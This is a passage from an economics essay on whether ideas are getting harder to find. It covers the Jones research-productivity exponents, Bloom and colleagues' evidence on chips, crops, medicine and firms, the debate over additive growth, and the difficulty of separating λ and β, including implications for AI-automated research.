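In Benjamin Jones's model, the amount researchers must learn rises as a power of A, so this burden adds a constant amount to β. The real burden may grow less regularly, because a new theory can replace many separate facts and better teaching can shorten training.

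A researcher who had read everything and never aged would escape this burden almost completely. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 3, with 2 coming from the rarity of good techniques and 1 from the burden. Without the burden, β would be 2. If λ is 1, the returns to research would then rise from one third to one half, so doubling research effort would eventually raise A by 41% instead of 26%.

### Rising difficulty within an industry

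Segerstrom (1998), in *Endogenous Growth without Scale Effects*, offers another explanation for why research rose while patenting and growth did not. In his model, firms in each industry compete to improve its product. The rate of innovation is proportional to research effort divided by an index of difficulty, which grows in proportion to the rate of innovation.

Suppose each innovation improves the product by 10% and raises the difficulty index by 33%. Since 1.1 cubed is about 1.33, difficulty rises with the cube of A, so β is 3. This exponent is constant because Segerstrom assumes that each innovation raises difficulty by the same percentage. The model does not explain what makes innovation harder, and every researcher faces the same index, no matter how much they have read.

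*Endogenous Growth Without Scale Effects: Comment* (Li, 1998) objects that the difficulty index rises with research effort even when the research fails, so if an industry goes years without an innovation, the next one keeps getting harder. Li argues instead that difficult projects cause failures, and proposes a version in which only past successes raise difficulty. Kortum's model avoids the objection because a failed draw doesn't change the record.

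Li also allows progress in one industry to make research easier in others. If one industry doubles its quality while the others don't improve, its researchers innovate half as often. If all industries double their quality together, the rate of innovation might fall by only 29%, or not at all if the help from other industries is strong enough. Research could therefore get harder in any industry that advances alone without getting harder for the economy as a whole, so a β estimated for a single industry may be too high for the whole economy.

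### Duplication among simultaneous researchers

In all these explanations, earlier progress makes research harder. Duplication is a separate problem that arises when people work at the same time, and the exponent λ measures it. Kortum's model has no duplication. Each draw is independent, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of useful draws, and λ is one.

Now suppose there are 100 equally promising techniques and each researcher picks one at random to test. Fifty researchers will test about 40 different techniques, because some pick the same one. A hundred researchers will test about 63. Doubling the number of researchers raises useful output by 60%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7. With only a few researchers λ would be close to one, and with thousands it would be close to zero, so λ need not be constant either.

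The amount of duplicated work also depends on timing. If the 100 researchers work in ten groups of ten, and each group publishes its results before the next one starts, they test about 90 different techniques instead of 63. Wasted work leaves A unchanged, so it does not make later discoveries harder.

Duplication is worse when researchers crowd into the same field. In Benjamin Jones's model, each person has fewer ideas when more people share a specialism. If doubling their number cuts each person's output by 16%, total output rises by 68%, and λ is 0.75. Researchers who rely on similar AI tools might crowd together. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. But they also cite work by Hill and Stein on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein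 structures. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on those with known structures.

Reading everything published would not prevent duplication, because rivals have not yet published their current work. In the example of the 100 techniques, a shared list of who is testing what would prevent duplication completely.

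## What chips, crops, medicine and firms show

Economy-wide figures cannot show whether research is getting harder or just spreading over more products, as in the variety models. To test this, Bloom and colleagues (working paper 2017, final version 2020) measured research productivity for computer chips, four crops, medical treatments and individual firms. They found that in almost every case, a constant research effort does not produce constant percentage growth.

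The opposite possibility is that every product runs into limits, but new ones keep the economy growing, as steam power, then electricity, then semiconductors did. Research productivity would then fall for each product but not for the economy as a whole. Aggregate US research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, which counts against this. The explanation could still hold if all the extra researchers went into improving existing products, while a constant number kept inventing new kinds of product at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues think this unlikely, because they know of no growth model in which that number would stay constant as the population grew.

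### Counting researchers and ideas

Most of the available data are research budgets, not numbers of researchers, so Bloom and colleagues divide each budget by the average income of US men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of graduates the budget could hire, even if the laboratory spends part of it on equipment.

Dividing research spending by a wage matters because wages rise with technology. Suppose 1,000 researchers raise A by 2% a year until it has doubled, and their pay doubles too. Growth per dollar has halved, although the same 1,000 people still produce the same 2%. Dividing spending by the wage gives 1,000 researchers at both dates, which correctly shows that research has not become harder. One weakness of using graduates' average income as the wage is that graduates may have become less able as more people went to college. Their average income would then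 have risen too slowly, which would exaggerate the growth in research effort. Using GDP per person instead gave similar results.

Each case needs its own measure of progress, which has to match the research that the budget pays for. For crops, Bloom and colleagues use the harvest per acre rather than per farmer, because tractors and satellite navigation raise the harvest per farmer but the budgets cover only seeds and crop protection. They also considered solar panels, the price of light and the cost of sequencing a human genome, but could not measure the research behind them. The sample therefore consists of established technologies with good records.

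### Chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This amounts to 35% a year with continuous compounding, the method Bloom and colleagues use, or about 41% from one year to the next. The pace was so steady from 1971 to 2014 that they treat it as constant.

They measured effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers worldwide. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they counted only part of the budget, based on the share of the company's patents that concerned semiconductors. Effort rose 18-fold. Because growth stayed constant, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or 6.8% a year.

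Other reasonable ways of adding up the budgets give factors between 8 and 26. Intel's budget alone gives a factor of 347, which is misleading because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. The final version of the study also includes a check that uses the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity instead of the number of transistors. By that measure, research productivity fell by a factor of 5 to 13 from 1975 to 2011.

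### Crops

US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Bloom and colleagues smoothed the yields to remove the effects of weather, then compared yield growth with public and private research spending on each crop. Their narrow measure of research effort covers only plant breeding and genetic modification, while their broad measure adds crop protection, such as developing pesticides and herbicides.

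Between 1969 and 2009, research effort on corn rose 23-fold by the narrow measure and fivefold by the broad one, while research productivity fell by factors of 52 and 12. Productivity fell by more than effort rose because growth in corn yields also slowed.

Cotton is the exception. The growth rate of its yields almost tripled over the period. On the narrow measure, which counts only breeding research, effort rose more than tenfold, so research productivity fell nearly fourfold. On the broad measure, which also counts research on crop protection, effort rose by only 70%, and research productivity rose by about two thirds.

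Yields could also understate progress if farmers had moved onto poorer land. Bloom and colleagues reply that the acreage of some crops shrank, and that land quality would have had to fall implausibly fast to explain the results. State-level data showed the same pattern.

### Medicine

Life expectancy in the United States has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Because this growth is not exponential, Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in absolute gains rather than percentage growth.

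The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year showed little trend between 1970 and 2015, while research spending rose steeply. Approvals per unit of research effort fell elevenfold by 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of their starting level by 2014. This measure counts minor and major drugs equally.

For cancer and heart disease, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the years of life saved by falling death rates. It multiplies the share of deaths caused by the disease, the years of life a typical victim loses and the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. If a disease causes 20% of deaths and takes ten years from each victim, a 5% fall in its death rate saves 0.1 years per person. Research budgets for individual diseases weren't available, so the paper measures effort by the number of scientific publications on each disease, counting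 either all of them or only those that report clinical trials.

Bloom and colleagues measured the productivity of cancer research as the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each publication. When they counted only publications on clinical trials, productivity fell from more than eight years in 1985 to just over one in 2006. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 years to less than one. When they counted all publications on cancer, productivity fell by only a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. On both measures it rose until the mid-1980s before falling, so ideas in a field can become easier to find before they become harder.

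### Firms

Chips, crops and medicine may not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also used Compustat, a database of companies listed on US stock markets. They measured output by growth in sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker, and averaged that growth over each decade.

Among the 469 firms with three decades of sales data, research effort rose by a factor of 3.8 on average, while research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2. Firms differed widely, with research productivity rising in about 12% of them and staying roughly constant in only about 4%.

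Sales can grow for many reasons besides research, so the evidence from firms is weaker than that from chips or crops. Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a firm's output shrank, reasoning that innovation does not cause shrinkage. When they kept such firms and set all growth below 1% to 1%, research productivity still fell 7.9-fold. The final version adds US census data on manufacturers, whose research productivity fell by 7.8% a year, or 6% when measured using the number of scientists instead of spending.

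### From research productivity to β

With λ equal to one, research productivity is θ · A^(−β), so β is the annual percentage fall in research productivity divided by the annual percentage growth of A. The table gives both rates. Where there are two figures, the first uses the narrow measure of effort and the second uses the broad one. For diseases, the narrow measure is clinical trials and the broad one is all publications.

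| Case | Growth of A, % a year | Change in research productivity, % a year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 1.6 | −5.1 | 3.1 |
| Moore's law, 1971–2014 | 35 | −6.8 | 0.2 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 1.4 | −9.9 / −6.2 | 7.2 / 4.5 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 1.2 | −7.3 / −4.4 | 6.3 / 3.8 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 1.4 | −3.4 / +1.3 | 2.5 / −0.9 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 0.9 | −6.1 / −3.3 | 6.8 / 3.7 |
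| New drugs, 1970–2015 | – | −3.5 | – |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | – | −5.1 / −0.6 | – |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | – | −10.1 / −6.8 | – |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | – | −7.2 / −3.7 | – |
| Listed firms, sales | 10 | −11.1 | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, stock market value | 10 | −9.2 | 0.9 |
| Listed firms, employment | 8 | −14.5 | 1.8 |
| Listed firms, sales per worker | 4 | −4.5 | 1.1 |

The β of 3.1 for the US economy comes from the published article; the working paper has 3.4. The β values for crops and firms come from the working paper. In those rows and the first, the growth rate of A is the third column divided by the fourth. Medicine has no β because its output is not a percentage growth rate.

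Bloom and colleagues give no margins of error for β. Erdil and colleagues later tried to estimate them for the US economy using the same data. Bloom and colleagues did check how their results change if λ is 0.75. Most of the falls in research productivity then shrink by about a quarter, and the small fall for all cancer publications becomes a small rise.

### A fast fall in research productivity is not a large β

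Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet β is about 15 times smaller for chips because chips improved much faster. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times. Each doubling raised the effort needed to maintain that pace by only about 14%, but these increases compounded to a factor of about 18. For the US economy, a single doubling of total factor productivity raises the effort needed to maintain the pace almost ninefold.

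How fast research productivity falls depends on both β, which measures how much harder each advance makes the next one, and how quickly advances arrive. If the chip industry had kept its research effort constant since 1971, chips would have improved more slowly, so research productivity would also have fallen more slowly, even with the same β.

Bloom and colleagues explain why companies spent heavily on chip research while its productivity was falling sharply. Chips are useful almost everywhere, so demand for better ones grew fast enough to justify ever larger research budgets. Those budgets produced rapid progress, which used up the easier ideas.

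The small β for chips also corresponds to high returns to research. With λ equal to one, r is about five, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of chip density. The estimate of r does not depend on λ. If λ is 0.75, β is about 0.15 and r is still about five. Bloom and colleagues likewise note that how often an industry must double its research to sustain its growth does not depend on λ.

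### β depends on the unit of A

β depends on the unit in which A measures progress, so differences in β between chips and corn don't by themselves show that good ideas are much less scarce for chips. Engineers could measure progress in chips by the density of transistors or by the spacing between them. Halving the spacing in both directions fits four times as many transistors on the same area, so the same chip shows a fourfold improvement in density but only a twofold improvement in spacing.

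In general, suppose that a second measure of technology, B, equals A^k. When A grows by 1%, B grows by k%. The growth rate of B is then

k · θ · S^λ · A^(−β) = k · θ · S^λ · B^(−β/k)

The difficulty exponent for B is β/k, while λ stays the same. The returns to research, λ/β, become k · r.

For spacing, k is one half. A β of 0.2 for density becomes 0.4 for spacing, and r falls from 5 to 2.5, although the chips and the research behind them are the same. β and r can change much more if B measures economic value. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of density makes a computer only 5% more valuable to its users. Then k is about 0.07, and the β for value is about 2.8, close to the figure for the US economy.

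We cannot use the values of β in the table to rank chips and corn by how quickly ideas for improving them get harder to find, because a 1% increase in transistors per chip and a 1% increase in corn harvested per acre are not comparable amounts of progress. Bloom and colleagues conclude that chips have much weaker diminishing returns than the economy as a whole. That is true when progress is measured by chip density and total factor productivity, but another unit could shrink or reverse the gap.

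Some results stay the same when the unit changes. If k is positive, β keeps its sign, so evidence that progress gets harder in percentage terms doesn't depend on whether we measure density or spacing. The annual percentage fall in research productivity doesn't change either, because a new unit multiplies every growth rate by the same k. So it is meaningful to say that chip research had to double about every ten years to sustain Moore's law, and US research as a whole about every 13 years to sustain economic growth.

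But a value of r can't be interpreted until the unit of A is fixed. The threshold of one for self-improving AI applies only if A is measured so that doubling it also doubles research effort. An r of five for transistors per chip does not show that the threshold is met, because doubling transistors need not double research effort.

### Percentage growth as the yardstick

Changing from A to A^k does not settle whether percentage growth is the right measure. DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, a comment on the working paper, accepted that ideas were getting harder to find by this standard but asked why it should be the benchmark. DeLong also wrote, in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, that exponential models should not always be the default just because they are easy to write down.

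If we count absolute gains instead, the result for chips reverses. The number of transistors added per chip each year doubled every two years, while research effort doubled every ten. A researcher in 2014 therefore added about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip as a researcher in 1971.

For the US economy, measuring absolute gains instead of proportional growth makes less difference. If A grows by 1.6% a year, absolute gains double about every 43 years, but effort grew by 4.3% a year, doubling about every 16 years. Absolute gains per researcher therefore still fell, by a factor of about 12 instead of 41. For corn, the fall on the narrow measure is about 30-fold instead of 52-fold. When λ is one, absolute gains per researcher fall whenever β is above one, which is true for the whole economy and for every crop measure except the broad one for cotton. For firms, β is close to one on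 three of the four measures, so absolute gains per researcher would have changed much less.

Total factor productivity may grow by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that straight lines describe its growth better than exponential curves across countries and periods. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tested this further. It describes US productivity after the Second World War as starting at 1 in 1947 and rising by 0.025 every year. Growth therefore starts at 2.5% a year and falls to half that after 40 years, once productivity has doubled. If so, the slowdown that puzzled economists occurred because the same yearly gain is a smaller percentage of a higher level of productivity.

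The two patterns are hard to tell apart over short periods. After productivity has risen by 20%, a straight line and an exponential curve that started at the same rate are only about 2% apart. Callum Jones and colleagues therefore compared how well each model forecast US productivity ten years ahead, using data from 1890 to 2022. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% probability. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1960s, but from about 1980 the probability of the additive model was close to one, apart from a dip in the 2000s. The additive model also made better forecasts for most of the 23 countries they examined. In the paper's NBER version, they claim strong evidence only for the United States and describe the international data as consistent with it.

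A participant in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear*, an online exchange about the 2022 paper, pointed to a critique arguing that exponential curves do better over longer periods, and that the straight line does well in recent data mainly because of how the model treats random errors. Callum Jones and colleagues partly answer the second objection. They find that the additive model also has smaller forecast errors on US data, a comparison that ignores what each model assumes about uncertainty.

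The first objection is harder to dismiss, because Philippon's additive model fits only if the annual gains change in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930. In the later paper's US data, the annual gain roughly triples around 1930. So growth may be additive for several generations but not over several centuries.

Additive growth also does not show that research has stayed equally productive. Callum Jones and colleagues conclude that φ is close to zero for the whole economy, so β is close to one. This would follow if research effort had been constant. But if effort rose 23-fold while productivity gained the same absolute amount each year, each researcher contributed less and less even in absolute terms, and β must be well above one. Callum Jones and colleagues object that formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovative activity. Their conclusion about β therefore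 requires total effort to have grown much less than measured effort.

Bloom and colleagues have good reason to use percentages, because the models they test predict that a constant number of researchers will produce constant percentage growth. In medicine they instead count approved drugs and years of life, and research productivity still falls, though only slightly on the broadest measure for cancer.

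Their more general defence is that research effort has a strong upward trend and growth rates do not. In most cases, effort doubled every 10 to 15 years, so research productivity could have been constant only if a better measure of output showed growth rates doubling just as often. Adding one percentage point to growth in every year would not come close to closing the gap. This defence is persuasive against ordinary measurement error, but it does not answer DeLong's objection about chips, where absolute gains did rise faster than effort.

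### Why harder ideas need not mean stagnation

Over 43 years, chip research became 18 times less productive, measured as percentage improvement per unit of research effort. Chips still improved at a constant rate because research effort grew enough to offset the decline. Progress slows when effort grows too slowly to do this.

Over the very long run, growth has even accelerated. If income per person had always grown at 2% a year, an income of $40,000 in 2000 would imply about a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000. As Romer has pointed out, nobody could have lived on that, so growth must have been much slower for most of the past thousand years. Ideas may have been getting harder to find throughout that time, but the number of people looking for them grew enormously.

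Bloom and colleagues compare the situation to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. They suggest that slower growth in research effort may have contributed to the worldwide productivity slowdown in the 15 years before their study.

Slower percentage growth can also go with large absolute gains. In Philippon's model, the percentage growth rate falls towards zero, but living standards rise by a larger amount each year because better technology also encourages investment in machinery. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* concludes from Philippon's work that falling growth rates need not disappoint anyone as long as the annual gains stay high.

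Research productivity can also fall for reasons other than ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may do more research to protect their market position, and that governments may be spending too little on basic science. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes the fall to markets, which it argues have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity. If such causes explain part of the fall, the measured β overstates how much harder discovery has become, and better institutions could recover some of the lost productivity.

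## Why the two exponents cannot be separated in trending data

Bloom and colleagues had to assume a value for λ, usually λ = 1, before they could calculate β, because they could not estimate it from their data. When technology and research effort both grow steadily, any λ fits the data as long as β is in the right proportion to it, so only their ratio, r, can be estimated. The ratio is enough to extend the old trend, but not to predict how far growth would jump if research effort suddenly rose, as it might if AI systems took over research.

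### Two pairs of exponents on one steady path

Taking logarithms turns the Jones equation into a sum:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ + λ · log S − β · log A

Suppose effort grows by 4% a year and technology by 2%. The effects of rising effort and rising difficulty cancel, as they do on any balanced growth path, so r is 0.5 and β is twice λ.

Steady growth data identify only the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 1 with a β of 2 fits as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1. Over 50 years, effort rises 7.4-fold and technology 2.7-fold. S^λ and A^β both rise 7.4-fold with the first pair and 2.7-fold with the second, so growth stays at 2% either way. The pairs need different values of θ, but nobody can observe θ separately. Another 50 years of equally steady data would not help, because the two effects would cancel in those years as well.

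Now suppose that effort doubles overnight and then goes on growing by 4% a year. The two pairs no longer give the same path.

| | λ = 1, β = 2 | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of A before the doubling | 2% | 2% |
| Immediately after | 4% | 2.8% |
| Ten years after | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| 25 years after | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Extra A after ten years | 15% | 8% |
| Extra A in the end | 41% | 41% |

Growth at first rises by 100% with a λ of 1 and by 41% with a λ of 0.5. The final gain in A is the same in both cases because it depends only on r, but for the first decade or so the economy with the higher λ gains about twice as much. A bigger jump in effort widens the gap. A tenfold rise would at first raise growth tenfold with a λ of 1 but only 3.2-fold with a λ of 0.5.

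Even r is harder to measure once growth is no longer steady. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate r from the ratio of growth rates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which models AI systems that speed up AI research. They consider this method reasonable for the past, when AI algorithms improved at a fairly steady rate, but they do not expect the ratio to equal r if AI pushes research off its balanced growth path.

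### What the US data can show

Real economies depart from their growth trends, and these departures could in principle separate the exponents. If effort grows unusually fast for a few years, λ determines how much growth rises immediately, and β determines how quickly that increase fades. This works only if the data contain enough such episodes.

In data for the United States, total factor productivity and the number of researchers move too closely together to separate the two exponents reliably, a problem statisticians call collinearity. Erdil and colleagues took both series, which cover 1948 to 2014, from Bloom and colleagues' study. The correlation between them is 0.974, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of observations for telling the exponents apart by 1 − ρ². Here that factor is about 0.05,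 so 67 yearly observations are worth about three. At this correlation, it would take some 1,300 years of data to separate the exponents as precisely as 67 years of uncorrelated series could.

Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones equation to these data anyway and estimated β at 5.4 (standard error 2.5) and λ at 1.3 (standard error 0.8). Within two standard errors, β could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 10.4 and λ from about −0.3 to 3.0. Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 is well inside the range for β, but so are values with very different implications.

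The best-fitting exponents give an r of about 0.25, close to the 0.27 obtained by dividing average productivity growth (1.41%) by average effort growth (5.15%) over the same years. A fit that overestimates λ must also overestimate β to match the trend, so the ratio is better determined than either exponent. Erdil and colleagues refitted the equation to 100 resampled versions of the data. In six of them λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. In the other 94, r had a median of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.06.

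But the data do not rule out a λ of zero. If λ were zero, measured research effort would have no effect on productivity, and the ratio of the two growth rates would be a coincidence. A test of this possibility gave a p-value of 0.13, meaning that if effort had no effect, adding it to the model would still improve the fit at least this much about 13% of the time by chance. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove US productivity must have reasons from outside these data. Given such reasons, r and the finding that β is well above zero are reliable, but otherwise neither deserves much trust.

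This is a serious objection to treating the US figure as a measurement, but it is not evidence that research is useless. The data have so little independent variation that the test could easily have missed a real effect, and they do not reject a λ of one or two either.

The choice of λ also affects whether past discoveries help or hinder later researchers. If r is 0.32, the published value for the US economy, a λ of 1 implies a β of 3.1, a λ of 0.5 implies 1.6, and a λ of 0.2 implies 0.6. Even absolute gains get harder if β is above one, which requires a λ above 0.32. Someone who thinks that researchers duplicate most of each other's work, and so favors a low λ, can accept the same trend and still hold that existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier.

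### Four ways to estimate the exponents

Erdil and colleagues compare four methods. The simplest divides the growth rate of A by the growth rate of S. It needs almost no data, but it estimates only r, and the estimate can be badly wrong when growth is not balanced. If the growth of effort in the example above drops from 4% to 1%, technology at first keeps growing at nearly 2%, so the ratio is close to 2 instead of 0.5. For one chess program, Erdil and colleagues found that the growth ratio was about three times their more careful estimate of r.

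Bloom and colleagues use a variant of this method, dividing the fall in research productivity by the rise in A. Erdil and colleagues advise against it because it relies on an approximation that can fail when researchers average growth over long periods. For the US economy, though, they calculate that it distorts β by only a few percent.

Linear regression fits the logarithmic equation directly, finding the values of λ and β that best predict the logarithm of the growth rate from the logarithms of S and A. The method is easy to apply, but it fails if technology ever stands still or declines, because the growth rate is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. Measured US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues could not use regression for it. Averaging over longer periods can remove the declines, but effort then changes a lot within each period, which makes the approximation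 behind the regression less accurate.

Maximum likelihood can cope with declines. The researcher writes down a model of how luck makes progress fluctuate, then finds the exponents that would have made the observed history most probable. Erdil and colleagues used this method for the US estimates above. It works best with plenty of data and the right model of luck. If the model is wrong, even unlimited data may not lead to the correct exponents. A model might assume that each research project succeeds or fails independently, or that all research in a given year shares the same luck. Erdil and colleagues report that switching between these similar-looking assumptions substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r. Theory gives little guidance on which to choose.

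Bayesian inference is meant for cases with very few data. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the exponents before anyone looks at the data, and uses the data to update it. Erdil and colleagues chose a deliberately vague prior, which gave each exponent a 90% chance of being between 0.08 and 12.7. That put r anywhere from 0.03 to 37. For several kinds of software, a single figure for long-run progress narrowed the range of r a great deal but left λ and β very uncertain. But such scarce data cannot test whether the Jones equation holds, and the answer partly reflects the prior. Erdil and colleagues still prefer this method to dividing growth rates, which relies on the same equation and gives no margin of error.

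More sophisticated statistics can describe the uncertainty honestly, but no method can recover information that two nearly parallel trends do not contain.

### Averages across earlier studies

Many economists have estimated the exponents from other data, such as patents in different countries or firms. These comparisons can help because research effort does not follow the same trend in every country or firm. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected earlier estimates in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. They range from 0.10 to 0.85 for λ and from −0.44 to 0.98 for β. The estimates of β differ even on whether percentage growth gets harder. Within one study of rich countries, by Michael Porter and Scott Stern, different versions of the model gave values of β from −0.19 to 0.98.

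In *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, Neves and Sequeira (2018) statistically combined the results of many studies, a method called meta-analysis, to estimate how strongly existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge. They found that this exponent, φ, is on average "less than but close to one". Since φ equals 1 − β, β is slightly above zero. An earlier version of the meta-analysis, *The Production of Knowledge* (2017), reported a confidence interval for φ that extended above one, which would allow β to be zero, as in Romer's model, or negative.

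In a companion study of duplication, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) found an average λ of about 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort would at first raise growth by only 15%, and a tenfold increase would raise it by 58%. They also found some evidence of publication bias, where journals are more likely to publish some results than others, so the published average may differ from what all the research would show.

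Calculating r from these two averages would be risky because a small error in β changes r a lot. If λ is 0.2, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises r from 1 to 2. Both values of r are several times the 0.25 to 0.32 for US productivity. One reason may be that some of the studies measure knowledge by the stock of patents. As with transistor density and spacing, a different unit for A changes β and r even if the research is the same.

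A λ of 0.2 may also be too low. Errors in measuring effort add variation unrelated to progress, which makes progress look less sensitive to effort than it is. Sequeira and Neves found higher values of λ in studies that used instrumental variables, which can correct for this. In the 2017 meta-analysis, such studies also had lower values of φ, and so higher values of β. The averages suggest that duplication is substantial, but they do not estimate λ precisely enough to predict the effect of automation.

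### Sudden changes in research effort

The best way to separate the exponents would be to change research effort abruptly. A would hardly change in the first few months, so the initial jump in the growth rate would depend only on λ. If effort doubled and the growth rate rose by 41%, λ would be 0.5. The speed at which growth then faded would give β. Alternatively, a researcher could take λ from the jump and r from the long-run trend, and divide λ by r to get β.

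The change in research effort must come from outside the research process. Companies may hire more researchers when a field looks promising. Effort and progress would then rise together even if the extra researchers contributed nothing, and the estimate of λ would be too high. If companies instead hired more researchers because progress was slowing, the estimate would be too low. Economists deal with this by looking for an instrument, something that affects progress only through research effort. Erdil and colleagues found no instrument for their chess data that was both plausible and well enough recorded.

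Government budgets are a promising source, because Congress often changes research funding for political reasons. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified every major postwar change in research funding for the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They used the historical record and statistical controls to isolate changes that were largely unexpected and plausibly unrelated to other causes of productivity growth. They then followed the economy for up to 15 years after each change, using data from 1948 to 2021.

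Unexpected increases in civilian research funding raised productivity slowly, with an effect clearly distinguishable from zero only after 8 to 15 years. When an increase raised the government's research capital (its accumulated past research spending, less depreciation) by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%. Patents and the number of researchers rose too. Part of the productivity gain probably came from schools, roads and other public works that state and local governments built in the same years. After removing that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that 1% more government research capital directly raises productivity by about 0.11%. The results for military research were inconclusive.

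These results are much better evidence that research raises US productivity than two parallel trends are, and they weaken the case for a λ of zero. They also roughly agree with the usual value of r. Since the war, government research capital has averaged 6.6% of GDP and business research capital 6.3%, so a 1% increase in government research capital raises the total by about 0.5%. If public and private research are equally productive and r is 0.32, that increase should eventually raise productivity by about 0.16%, which is between the two estimates.

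Fieldhouse and Mertens do not estimate λ and β separately, and their method is poorly suited to doing so. Agencies spend new money gradually, and discoveries take years to affect productivity. By the time the effect is visible, the initial jump in growth and its later fading have merged into one cumulative gain. Economists would need to know the timing of that gain much more precisely to tell a λ of 1 from a λ of 0.5.

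Other studies that Fieldhouse and Mertens review use different sources of variation. Arnaud Dyèvre compared firms that relied to different degrees on federally funded research, and used differences in how lenient patent examiners are. Dyèvre found large effects on firms' productivity, and attributes about a third of the postwar slowdown in US productivity growth to falling government research spending. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that spending by the National Institutes of Health leads to more private patents. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found lasting gains in manufacturing in places where NASA spent research money during the race to the Moon. James Cloyne and colleagues found that corporate tax cuts raise business research spending and, later, productivity.

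Such studies can identify cause and effect more convincingly than national trends, but they usually cover only part of the effect. A firm or region may gain researchers that another loses, and its discoveries may help competitors elsewhere. *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* adds that one programme may not represent public research in general. Like the national study, these studies mostly measure how much a given amount of funding achieves, not how the effect divides between λ and β.

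AI companies could run cleaner experiments, because they control their own research budgets and can see the results sooner. Existing data from these companies are thin. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four companies between 2014 and 2024, and two versions of its model gave conflicting answers about how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets. Because full experiments would be expensive, they also suggest cheaper versions, such as varying AI labour instead of human labour. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for randomised computing budgets.

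The cheapest version is a survey in which companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or twice as much of both. If these are the only inputs, doubling both doubles research effort, so the last answer gives λ. A manager who expects 60% more progress implies a λ of about 0.7. The answer would be an opinion, but it would be about λ itself, which decades of smooth growth data cannot isolate.

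An experiment on single teams could still overestimate λ for the industry, because it would miss duplication between teams and between companies. A λ measured by doubling effort may also not hold for much larger increases. If extra researchers duplicate more and more work as their number grows, as in the earlier example of 100 techniques, λ would be lower for a hundredfold increase than for a doubling.

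## What counts as research effort and what counts as progress

An estimate of β can be precise and still wrong if the figures for research effort or technology measure the wrong thing. When both grow steadily,

β = λ · (growth of S) / (growth of A)

Overstating the growth of effort therefore makes β too high and r too low, and overstating the growth of technology makes β too low and r too high. An error in the level of effort affects neither estimate if it is the same proportion every year. If a survey misses half of all researchers every year, for example, only the constant θ changes. But if it misses half of them at the start and a tenth at the end, it overstates the rise in effort by a factor of 1.8.

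Delays between research and its results matter in a similar way. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the same year's researchers, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth for many years. A fixed delay doesn't affect the estimate of β while effort grows at a constant rate, because effort 20 years ago is then always the same fraction of effort today. But if effort growth has slowed, the research behind today's progress grew faster than current research does, and β is higher than the same-year calculation implies.

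### Where a field begins and ends

Young fields grow fast from a small base. Suppose an industry starts with 100 company researchers, while 900 people in universities and military laboratories work on the same problems. Forty years later there are 2,000 in companies and 2,000 elsewhere. Company research has grown 20-fold but total research only fourfold, so an economist who counts only company researchers will estimate a β more than twice as high as one who counts everyone.

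Including unrelated research can cause the same error if that research grew faster. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, make this objection to the 18-fold rise in chip research. Many of the companies in the sample also develop sensors, power supplies and radio chips, which benefit little from packing in more transistors. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips but don't manufacture them, account for the equivalent of 102,000 researchers in the 2014 data.

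Guzey and colleagues then show how four adjustments could reverse the result. The table adds the β and r that each step implies, assuming λ = 1.

| Cumulative adjustment | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
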